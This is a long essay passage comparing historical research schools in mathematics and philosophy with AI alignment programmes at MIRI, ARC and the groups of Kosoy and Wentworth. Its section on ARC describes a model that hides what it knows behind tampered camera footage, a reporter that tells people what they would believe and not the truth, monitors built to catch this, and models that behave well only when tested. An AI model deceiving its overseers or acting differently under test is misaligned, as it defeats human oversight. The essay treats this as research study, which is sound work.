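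An early contributor to the work on FairBot sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now building. He calls it extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy, and leaves open whether it deserves money or prestige. Other critics doubt that intelligence is simple enough for a theory as compact as those of physics. Ngo answers that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Newton and Darwin could test their theories against planets and animals, while a logical inductor is too slow to run on any problem of interest.

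Other critics describe MIRI as a single point of failure. For years it was the default choice for anyone who wanted to fund AI safety or work in it, so a mistake there could set back the whole field. By 2017 it was less dominant in funding. By Ngo's figures, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million that year, compared with nearly $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth also developed their own research programmes. But the criticism still applies to MIRI's unpublished research, because people who do not know what MIRI tried, or why it failed, may repeat it.

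## Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and the separate lineages of alignment theory

Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth each chose a different central problem for alignment theory, and each works on it with only a few colleagues. A researcher who has learned one of their programmes still has to learn the other two almost from scratch. MIRI's agent foundations team had a fourth programme until 2024. Dovetail, a small agent foundations research group, describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", a term derived from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that researchers have no agreed concepts, theories or methods, although here they largely agree on what they are trying to understand.

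### Christiano and the camera in the bank

Christiano says on his website that he has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and that he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a November 2016 blog post, "Prosaic AI alignment", he argued that companies might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, so researchers should work out how to align the kind of AI that already existed. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley.

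ARC's first problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), was how to get a model to report the information it has. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a physicist who visited the centre, illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict footage of a quiet room even though its internal calculations contain the information that the footage is false.

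An obvious solution is to train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions about the bank by reading the model's internal state, but this training gives no reason to expect an honest reporter. The trainers would score its answers in cases where they know the truth, and two very different reporters would get the same score. The honest one translates the information in the model's internal state, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and the trainers cannot score those cases correctly.

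### Heuristic arguments

In 2022 ARC turned to the more basic question of what it means to explain a network's behavior. Proving theorems about a large network seemed hopeless, so ARC looked for a formal theory of "heuristic arguments", which give a best estimate that further arguments can revise. Many of these arguments presume that two things are independent until someone points out a connection.

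Prime numbers are a good example. Near one million, about one whole number in 13.8 is prime. If primes were independent of each other, n and n + 2 would both be prime for about one n in 190. But if n is prime then it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and changes the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 changes it to one in 127. Making the same correction for the larger primes gives about one in 145, which agrees well with counts of such pairs, although none of these steps is a proof.

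ARC hoped to find arguments of this kind for why a model's predictions look good during training. A monitor could then flag any prediction that looked good for a different reason. The bank's footage normally shows a quiet room because nobody is there, but on the night of the burglary it shows one because someone tampered with it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and it would solve the problem of the dishonest reporter. But Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, wrote in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, he says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

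### Competing with random sampling, 2025–2026

For several years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for deciding when an explanation of a neural network was good enough. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman describes the standard it adopted in 2025. A network's average behaviour can be estimated by running it on random inputs. According to ARC's "matching sampling principle", a good explanation of the network should make it possible to estimate that average at least as accurately, in the same computing time, by reasoning from the network's structure.

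Neyman's motive is that sampling cannot find very rare catastrophes. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

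ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Suppose a network turns n bits into a number, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. Without further information, a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it would count 1 for each tested input and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest. This is a sensible precaution against a model that behaves well only during testing, though the answer seems perverse. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists and that the estimator should have it.

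The principle needed a correction, because an "explanation" could just state the average. ARC now requires the estimator to use the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. It also wants to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could explain them afterwards, but someone who had watched the training might be able to.

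In May 2026 ARC published its main result so far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple kind of neural network. For example, one neuron might multiply two inputs by 3 and 4, add the results, and output the total, or 0 if the total is negative. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which can be calculated without running the neuron. Outputs of later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the paper's algorithm also tracks how groups of neurons vary together, layer by layer.

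The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for an estimation algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output to within 30%, when sampling with a similar amount of computation would probably not have produced that output once. The algorithm still often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not tried to make it efficient on real hardware.

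The method works for untrained networks with random weights. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, updating the explanation after each step of training, is much harder. ARC has released a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest one it thought it more or less fully understood had 32. Winer admits that ARC has not fully understood a single non-trivial example of how to use a network's structure, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

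### How ARC finds and keeps researchers

Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government, and Jacob Hilton, who had also worked at OpenAI, ran ARC in his absence. The new standard of 2025 dates from this period, so the programme did not depend on its founder's presence, although Christiano contributed to the work on random networks.

Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was coming back as executive director. He describes the research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers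 obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

New researchers usually start with a trial. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers visiting posts of one to three months and expects to invite about half the visitors to stay, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*. ARC also takes scholars from MATS, the training programme through which Demski recruits. They work in ARC's office and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The visiting physicist found ARC much like a university computer science laboratory, where people spent their days arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

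The group remains small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the programme full time. ARC's former evaluations team, which tested what AI models can do, grew much faster after it became the independent organisation METR. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

### Kosoy's theory of learning agents

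Kosoy wants mathematical guarantees for agents that learn. Her 2018 "learning-theoretic agenda" starts from regret, the difference between what an agent earns and what it could have earned if it had known its environment from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays a coin on 60% of plays and another on 50%. An agent that tries each a thousand times and then plays only the better one loses about 100 coins by trying the worse one, which is negligible over a million plays. But trial and error doesn't work if one of the machines can end the game permanently, so Kosoy studied agents that can defer to a human adviser while they are still unsure.

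Standard guarantees also assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which is unrealistic because the world is far more complicated than any agent in it. Since 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed "infra-Bayesianism", in which an agent can leave some probabilities open. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it is worth 8 on average if the chance of rain is 20%, but only 4 if it is 60%. The agent compares the worst cases, 5 and 4, and takes the umbrella. An agent that assumed a 40% chance of rain would leave it at home, because that would be worth 6 on average.

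Kosoy has published a reading list for newcomers and mentored some through MATS. The mathematics is demanding, and Appel is still the best-known person to have joined her research programme.

### Wentworth's natural abstractions

Wentworth asks whether an AI will think in concepts that people can recognise. Someone who wants an AI to protect trees needs it to have something like the concept of a tree. Wentworth hypothesises that very different minds arrive at certain shared concepts because of how the world is structured.

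Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call the mathematical version of such a concept a "natural latent". If a bent coin is flipped ten thousand times, its bias is a natural latent because it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately. One can work out the bias from either half of the flips alone, and for someone who already knows it, seeing one half doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips, but Alice uses a natural latent A and Bob a natural latent B. Once we know A, the first and second halves of the flips are independent. Bob can calculate B from either half, and the two results always agree. Since the halves are independent given A, this is possible only if B has just one possible value once A is known, so A determines B. By the same argument B determines A, so Alice and Bob have in effect the same concept.

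This argument assumes that both of them use natural latents. A theorem about coins can't establish whether trained networks do, so answering that requires studying the networks. Wentworth has also trained newcomers through MATS, and in 2021 he published a study guide that recommends a wide range of mathematics and science courses. Kosoy's reading list is far more specialised, so even a diligent beginner would find it hard to follow both.

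### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for years, thought these founders showed that alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his view, Yudkowsky and Christiano gained nothing from each other's programmes, adding Wentworth sped up neither of them, and Kosoy's work overlapped with nobody else's. Sometimes a founder finds one or two people with a similar outlook, as Kosoy did with Appel. Soares guessed that colleagues and support staff could make a founder perhaps twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, without success.

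Soares did not blame anyone for this. He thought fields often grow when individuals go off on their own and later generations follow whoever found something impressive, citing Newton, Laplace, Hamilton, Einstein and Grothendieck. Grothendieck is an awkward example, because his pupils did combine their efforts for about ten years. But they could do this only because he already had a plan to divide among them, so they were closer to the followers Soares describes than to a team of equals.

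Soares also offered what he called a crappy toy model. If every founder's path would succeed after 30 years, the solution arrives 30 years after the first founder began, and adding more founders does not help. He acknowledged that real paths differ in length, so new people save some time, though not necessarily much.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. One path takes 30 years on average, as in Soares's model. The lengths of five independent paths divide the 40-year range into six gaps that are equal on average, so the shortest path takes an average of 10 + 40/6 years, or just under 17. The conclusion that more founders do not help therefore depends on all the paths being equally long.

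| Independent paths | Average length of the shortest | Chance that one succeeds within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23 years | 23% |
| 5 | 17 years | 49% |
| 10 | 14 years | 74% |

The table is probably too optimistic, because real paths may fail for the same reason and some lead nowhere. But the possibility of failure is a reason to want more founders. If five independent programmes each had the 10% chance of success that Christiano gives ARC, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded.

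ARC's recent work is also evidence that stacking depends on the stage a programme has reached. Winer calls the search for better estimators "extremely parallelizable". One academic can extend the method to the networks behind language models while another works on a problem from condensed matter physics. ARC could not have divided its work this way in 2021, when it was still trying to define the problem.

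### Miller's generations

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to Soares that founders also slow a field down, because their ideas are so compelling that talented young people adopt them and merely add details. He estimated that it takes at least 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to develop serious criticisms or find common ground between the founders, and 30 to 40 years for a field to mature. He thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old and would need at least another 25. He could not think of any group that had sped this process up.

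ARC's history counts against the first of these numbers. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, wrote three posts on obstacles to finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them on ARC's website about four years after ARC was founded. In Lwów, Łukasiewicz rejected his teacher's views on psychology and logic after eleven years. Miller could answer that Matolcsi criticised ARC's methods rather than Christiano's whole picture of alignment, and the Italian geometers waited about forty years for Zariski.

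The fate of Christiano's 2016 post fits Miller's account better. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, observes on the post's tenth anniversary that it gave the field more or less its standard way of thinking, even if people forgot the original arguments. Christiano, the founder in this case, revised his view himself rather than leaving that to a new generation. He now says the post put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding.

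Soares and Miller were both counting in decades, but there may not be that much time. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Both 17 and 25 years would then be too long. But Soares and Miller also assumed that people would do the research, whereas ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, and Christiano wants to hire someone to automate as much of their work as possible.

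### Problems for outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to bring in researchers from outside these lineages. Its Alignment Project publishes lists of open problems, sorted by academic field, with suggested reading for each. A specialist can choose a problem without first accepting anyone's research programme.

AISI's *Learning Theory* asks, for example, how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further for other tasks, and whether one can prove a limit on that speed. Another problem comes from debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. Some versions guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and AISI wants to know how to limit the harm a system could do in the rest.

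Many guarantees for learning agents apply only to ideal reasoners that no computer could run. In one question, AISI asks for a language for stating hypotheses that makes the best plan always quick to compute, and suggests two of Kosoy's constructions as possible starting points. AISI lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work, which suggests that few people had followed Kosoy in this direction.

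The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened its own research problem to outsiders through a contest with the company AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and have to predict the average activity of its neurons more accurately than sampling could with similar compute. They don't need to know about ELK or care about alignment. AIcrowd tells them that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, so they know where to look for improvements. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

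### The charge of insularity

Much of AI safety research still takes place among people who know each other well. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong instead of sending them to journals. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits newcomers only after they win the trust of existing members, even if they already work in alignment.

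David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked such researchers why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. One of the three common answers was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to AI interpretability reinvent methods that already exist. This is a real problem, and peer review by specialists in the older field would probably have prevented some of it.

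There is also a good case for small independent groups. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so the founders could hardly have worked on it inside universities. Companies have more money, but a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff from policy, communications and legal departments combed through papers for anything unflattering. Conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, a long time when new models appear every few months. These obstacles explain why people with a 10% chance of success set up on their own, though they would not excuse a group that refused outside criticism.

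Insularity harms some kinds of work more than others. Claims that an AI model is scheming against its developers depend on how researchers interpret its behaviour, and a circle of friends who expect scheming may be too quick to see it. ARC's estimates of random networks are much less vulnerable to this bias, because ARC has published the code and anyone can compare the results with sampling. But winning ARC's contest would only show that an entrant can estimate a random network better than ARC did. It would not show whether such estimates make a trained AI safer, and so far mostly the people who chose the problem have judged that question.

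## What the schools have in common and where they differ

This table compares the eight cases on the four questions from the opening section. The last row groups three small alignment programmes, although they share little except their aim.

| School | What the members shared | Who could check the results | Main achievement | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twardowski, Lwów and Warsaw | Standards of argument | Any logician for the logic, mostly readers of Polish for the philosophy | Many-valued logic, Tarski's definition of truth | War, murder and a hostile government |
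| Castelnuovo, Enriques and Severi, Italy | Problems and trust in geometric intuition | Trained geometers, who often missed errors | A classification of surfaces that is still in use | Stagnation, made worse by Fascism |
| Luzin, Moscow | Problems about functions and sets | Anyone who knew set theory | Analytic sets, a generation of leading mathematicians | Students changed fields, then denounced Luzin |
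| Wittgenstein, Cambridge | A way of handling philosophical puzzles | No agreed test | The private language argument | Slow loss of standing |
| Grothendieck, near Paris | A plan, a vocabulary and a taste | Any algebraic geometer, after long study | Étale cohomology | The leader left |
| Mochizuki, Kyoto | A theory and its vocabulary | Few people outside the circle | A disputed proof of the abc conjecture | Still active |
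| Yudkowsky and MIRI, Berkeley | Problems about ideal agents | Any logician for published theorems, no agreed test of their relevance | Logical induction | MIRI parted with the team |
| Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth | A separate programme for each founder | Any mathematician for theorems, no agreed test of their relevance | Estimates for random networks, infra-Bayesianism, natural latents | Still active |

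### Exact definitions and the cost of checking

Schools that worked from exact definitions corrected their mistakes quickly. Suslin refuted Lebesgue with one counterexample, while the Italians argued about the completeness theorem for decades. The Moscow and Rome schools were both doing mathematics in the same years, so subject alone does not explain the difference. Outsiders could check the Italian theorems once Zariski and Weil had supplied definitions.

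Outsiders also need access to the work. Twardowski's students published mostly in Polish, Wittgenstein's ideas circulated in copied notes, and MIRI kept much of its research private after 2018. Mochizuki's papers are public, but a newcomer needs years to read them, which keeps out nearly as many people as these other barriers do.

When members of a school share their teacher's taste as well as his problems, there may be nobody left to object when the school goes wrong, as happened with the Italians. Members of Grothendieck's seminar shared nearly everything, yet they caught a false claim about traces when one of them had to write it up. Their shared taste did harm by leading them to ignore modular forms. In these two schools, at least, whether proofs held up depended mostly on the definitions, while taste mainly affected which subjects the members never looked at.

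### Pupils who disagreed with the teacher

Łukasiewicz and Deligne both produced their best-known work by departing from their teachers' approaches, and both kept the respect of other researchers. Twardowski deserves some of the credit in Łukasiewicz's case, because he welcomed criticism. Grothendieck was disappointed by Deligne's proof and later accused him of burying his ideas, but neither did much harm to Deligne's reputation, because other mathematicians could check the proof.

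Luzin's students had that protection too, and they made their names in topology and probability regardless of what Luzin thought of those subjects. But the quarrel of 1936 was partly about who deserved credit for old ideas, which a mathematical proof could not settle.

Wittgenstein's pupils also pursued their own work, and three of them held his chair. But when they disagreed about what he had meant, they could only consult his manuscripts. Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth never had to break with a teacher, because each of them started a separate programme.

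This comparison involves some hindsight. Historians remember Deligne's decision to ignore the standard conjectures because his own route worked. A pupil who left a good programme to pursue an idea that failed would probably not appear in any history.

### Endings from inside and outside

War and persecution broke up the Lwów–Warsaw School, so its end is not evidence about the quality of its work. Grothendieck's seminar and MIRI's team ended when their leaders gave up on them. Other schools ended for both internal and external reasons. Soviet politics brought Luzin down, but most of his best students had already left his subject. The Italian school's proofs had begun to fail before Fascism drove out the people best able to correct them.

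When outside forces end a school, it loses its seminar, but its ideas can survive if somebody has written them down for people outside the school. This happened to the group around the algebraist Emmy Noether at Göttingen. Her students and young collaborators, known as "the Noether boys", had a reputation for roaming the town in an unruly mass, debating mathematics, according to *A Century of Noether's Theorem* (2019).

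On 25 April 1933 the education ministry barred Noether from teaching by telegram, under a new law against Jewish and politically suspect civil servants. Kitagawa's *Moscow, Oxford, or Princeton* quotes a petition in which her doctoral students wrote that she had "founded a mathematical school" and that political differences had not disturbed their ties with her. But one of her doctoral students, Werner Weber, was among the Nazi informants. Noether went on teaching privately that summer. She hoped to build a new school in Moscow, where Luzin's former student Aleksandrov tried to get her a chair, but the Soviet authorities took too long to decide, and she went to Bryn Mawr.

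The Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden presented Emmy Noether's ideas in a textbook, *Moderne Algebra*, whose first volume appeared in 1930. He had attended her lectures in Göttingen and Emil Artin's in Hamburg, and the title page credits both, as *The Life and Times of Emmy Noether* notes.

One of Noether's main ideas concerned ideals, which are collections of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the larger system. Among the whole numbers, the multiples of 12 are an ideal. They lie inside the multiples of 6, which lie inside the multiples of 3, which lie inside the set of all whole numbers. Any such chain of ideals in the whole numbers has to stop, because each step replaces a number by a smaller divisor. In a system of polynomials with infinitely many unknowns x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, a chain can grow forever by adding one more unknown at each step.

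Earlier mathematicians had proved that ideals of polynomials can be broken into simpler ones, but their proofs used special properties of polynomials and of the complex numbers. Noether showed that it is enough for every growing chain of ideals to stop growing. Someone can test an unfamiliar system for this condition without having known Noether or anyone at Göttingen.

Van der Waerden organised the whole of algebra by defining groups, rings and fields by axioms and asking the same questions about each. The real numbers became one special case among many. Corry (2020), in *Noether's Contribution to the Rise of the Structural Approach in Algebra*, contrasts this with Heinrich Weber's textbook of 1895, which started from the familiar numbers and dominated the subject for almost thirty years. Weber had published abstract definitions of groups and fields in 1893, but they had little influence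 even on his own book.

Noether used to say that everything was already in the work of Richard Dedekind, a nineteenth-century number theorist. Corry points out that neither Dedekind nor several other forerunners had the chance to gather a stable group of students as she did. This suggests that her group helped spread the ideas. But Noether also had an excellent textbook writer in her audience, so one cannot separate the effect of the school from that of the textbook.

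### What the students of dismissed professors lost

The dismissals of 1933 also provide unusually good evidence about how teachers in general affect their students. The Nazi government dismissed professors for their descent or politics, which changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students. A simple comparison of departments is weaker evidence. At the ten best German mathematics departments, 25% of students became full professors, compared with 12% elsewhere, but this does not by itself show that they had better teaching, because able students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates.

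In 1933 and 1934, mathematics departments at German universities lost 41 of their 224 professors. Göttingen lost ten of seventeen, while many departments lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) used these losses to test whether students' prospects changed more in departments whose faculty had suddenly become weaker or stronger than in the others. It covered all 690 people with usable data who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938.

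Waldinger scored each professor by later citations to papers published from 1925 to 1932. A professor whose papers from those eight years received 16 citations scored 16/8 = 2. The quality of a department was the average score of its professors. The table gives the effect of raising this average by one standard deviation, a usual measure of how much a quantity varies:

| Outcome for the student | Average, all students | Effect of better faculty |
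|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in later life | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. According to Times Higher Education, the careers of students with highly cited supervisors suffered most.

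In a companion study, *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger found that professors of physics, chemistry and mathematics who kept their posts did not become less productive, even after losing very strong local colleagues. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that this is because professors depend more on their co-authors, wherever these are, while young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university. If this is right, a dominant teacher matters most to beginners, and a mature researcher can leave a school without losing much.

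Waldinger's evidence comes from theory-heavy work, so it applies directly to mathematical schools, but it concerns good teachers rather than dominant ones. Göttingen in 1932 had several famous mathematicians with different interests, and an average citation score cannot distinguish such a department from one dominated by a single person. Students who lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis may also have suffered from the disruption itself. Career success is also an imperfect measure of good work, because a student of Severi's could have become a professor and collected citations while publishing false theorems.

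### After the death of a star

Waldinger's study does not show how a dominant figure affects people outside the school. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares the words and subject headings of papers to find the narrow fields in which each had worked, then compared these fields with similar ones whose eminent researchers had not died.

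After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict. Everyone else published about 9% more, which made up for the whole decline within five years. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones did not rise. Most of these outsiders had previously done little or no work in the field and had not been the star's rivals. Their papers mostly drew on literature from outside the field.

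The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications at the National Institutes of Health, and only three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge someone so accomplished. After a star's death, entry by outsiders rose mainly in the fields of the most cited stars. It rose by about 7% in fields where the remaining researchers mostly wrote papers with one another, compared with 14% in more open fields, although this difference could be due to chance.

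Azoulay and colleagues warn against carrying their results over to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics with its very small teams. The results may therefore not apply to Severi, who dominated Italian geometry until his death at 82. A biologist can sometimes bring a technique into a neighbouring field quickly, but someone who wanted to enter Mochizuki's field would have to learn its vocabulary first, and might stay out even if the field had no star.

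Grothendieck's departure did not follow the pattern either, since the next great result came from Deligne, who had been one of his closest collaborators. This is only one case, but it shows why separate data for mathematics would be useful. The study also measures the effect of eminence more than the effect of shared taste, because a star of biomedicine does not necessarily head a school.

### How many schools can hold attention

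The sociologist Randall Collins bases his theory of philosophy on networks of teachers and pupils in Europe and Asia over more than two thousand years. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002), he finds that any creative period has at least two rival positions, usually three or more, and rarely as many as six. He calls this the "law of small numbers". He argues that people become important by having something to argue about, and that an audience can follow only a few arguments at once. When there are too many schools, some fail to recruit pupils and die out in the next generation. When only one position dominates, he expects stagnation because, as he writes in a blog post, creativity consists of opposing what already exists.

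Arthur Schopenhauer's career illustrates the theory. He had studied under Fichte and knew the leading circle of German idealists, but when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel was filling the lecture halls there, and Schopenhauer's philosophy looked like one more variant of Fichte's. He became famous only in the 1850s and 1860s, after people had turned against Hegel and, as Collins puts it, a slot had opened.

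The theory offers a different explanation for the decline of Wittgenstein's followers. Quine, Kripke and Lewis gave young philosophers other things to argue about, and an audience can follow only a few schools at once. Wittgenstein's followers could therefore have lost influence without running out of problems or losing an argument. The theory may also explain why quarrels among pupils can be so bitter, since pupils of one famous teacher start with similar advantages and compete for the same limited attention.

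Collins's law is hard to test on a particular case because the number of schools depends on how one divides them. Gellner, for example, counted Wittgenstein and the Oxford philosophers as one school, while Dummett separated them. Collins also judged philosophers' importance by how much space histories of philosophy give them. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, objects that this method reflects current opinion, so the schools now considered the best rank highest. The law may partly result from how historians write, if they cover only a few schools per period to keep their books readable.

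Collins leaves the modern natural sciences out of his theory, and its application to mathematics is doubtful. In the 1960s one programme dominated the foundations of algebraic geometry, yet the subject advanced rapidly. Mathematicians can test their ideas on hard theorems without needing rivals to argue with. The theory fits subjects such as philosophy better, because arguing with opponents is often the only way to test ideas there.

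### Forgotten schools

The eight schools in the table are a biased sample. Historians wrote about most of them because something remarkable happened there, and few memoirs describe seminars whose members all became competent schoolteachers.

Luck alone would produce some impressive-looking schools. Suppose each of a thousand teachers has ten research students, and every student has a 5% chance of becoming famous whoever the teacher is. Teachers would average 0.5 famous students each, but about eleven or twelve of them would have three or more. Historians might interview those teachers' students, learn about the weekly seminar and the exacting corrections, and conclude that these made the students successful.

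Luck of this kind cannot explain Luzin, who had far more than three famous students. Selection might explain part of the schools' success, because a teacher with a reputation attracts gifted students from elsewhere, and some teachers then choose among them. Twardowski's preliminary year weeded out students who would not do the work, so those who reached his seminar would probably have done better than average under any teacher.

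To find out what effect schools have, researchers would need a list that someone could have made before knowing how the schools turned out, such as every research seminar in German mathematics in 1900, including ordinary ones like those at Halle and Leipzig. For each seminar, they would record whether one person chose the problems, whether outsiders could test the results, and what later became of the members and their theorems.

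One would also need students who could have joined a school but did not. Waldinger cites a 2002 study by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger that compared American undergraduates who had been accepted by similar sets of colleges. It found that attending a more selective college did not raise earnings in general, though it did for students from disadvantaged families. A training programme such as MATS could follow applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. This would measure the benefit of the programme, but not of any particular mentor unless MATS also recorded which applicants could have worked with which mentors.

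Without such comparisons, the eight cases can show how a school may succeed or fail, but not how often. They also cannot show that a dominant teacher is better than several good ones.

### How far alignment theory fits

Alignment theory most resembles the older schools in its conceptual claims. A logician can check a proof that two FairBots cooperate, just as Post could have checked Łukasiewicz's tables, but these checks don't settle whether FairBot is a good model of an AI system or whether ½ is a good way to represent an undecided future. Wittgenstein's pupils had less to guide them than either group, because they had no calculations.

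Outsiders can at least partly check some work in alignment theory, however. ARC now has a numerical target that an outsider can try to beat, and Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts makes predictions about trained networks. Neither programme yet has an outside check on whether its results make an AI system safer.

The older schools are least comparable to an alignment school in how much time they had to correct mistakes. The Italian geometers took seventeen years to notice the gap in their first proofs of the completeness theorem, and about half a century to get proper foundations, mostly from abroad. If powerful AI is only a few years away, an alignment school cannot count on the next generation to correct its founder. But AI may also correct mistakes faster than any generation of students could. The older cases are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake a school makes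 than to how long the mistakes last.

MIRI's founders closed their programme because they expected it to be too slow. No other founder in the table did quite this. Wittgenstein resigned his chair but kept working on philosophy, and Grothendieck left his institute mostly for political and personal reasons. Severi might have served his subject better if he had admitted defeat in 1944 instead of lecturing on the missing proof for years. Christiano went further than MIRI by saying in advance that ARC should find out within about a year if its approach is failing. Outsiders can hold him to account more easily as a result, provided ARC publishes what it finds.

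However, a school's ideas can still be right after its founder loses hope in them. The Italians' fundamental theorem was true even though their proofs failed, and Deligne succeeded with Grothendieck's tools after Grothendieck had left.

Teaching through forums has advantages over teaching in a closed classroom. Anyone could read Yudkowsky's essays and post criticism below them, while people had to attend Wittgenstein's classes for a term to judge them. Soares came to MIRI by posting his own explanation of a technical paper and didn't need a professor's recommendation.

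A forum passes on vocabulary more easily than skill. Ryle complained about students who talked in Wittgenstein's tone of voice without having met him, and a reader of LessWrong can learn the term "paperclip maximiser" in an afternoon. Twardowski corrected a summary from every beginner every week, and Grothendieck returned drafts covered in pencil marks. Forum comments rarely provide such detailed correction, because nobody is obliged to read a stranger's post closely or insist on a second draft. Weekly meetings with a mentor, of the kind Demski and ARC offer, are closer to the old seminar, but they reach very few people.

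Soares says that alignment theorists do not "stack". They are still looking for the right definitions, and in that respect they are more like Noether's predecessors than her students.

### What machine-checked proof changes

Mathematicians cannot check every result they use, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains. This gives members of an established school an advantage over strangers. When the proof assistant Lean has checked a proof, readers have much less reason to care who taught the author or which journal printed the paper.

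Until recently such checking was too slow to matter much. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about twenty work-years. AI systems can now read an ordinary paper and write the formal proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its AI had produced 13 million lines for it in eleven days.

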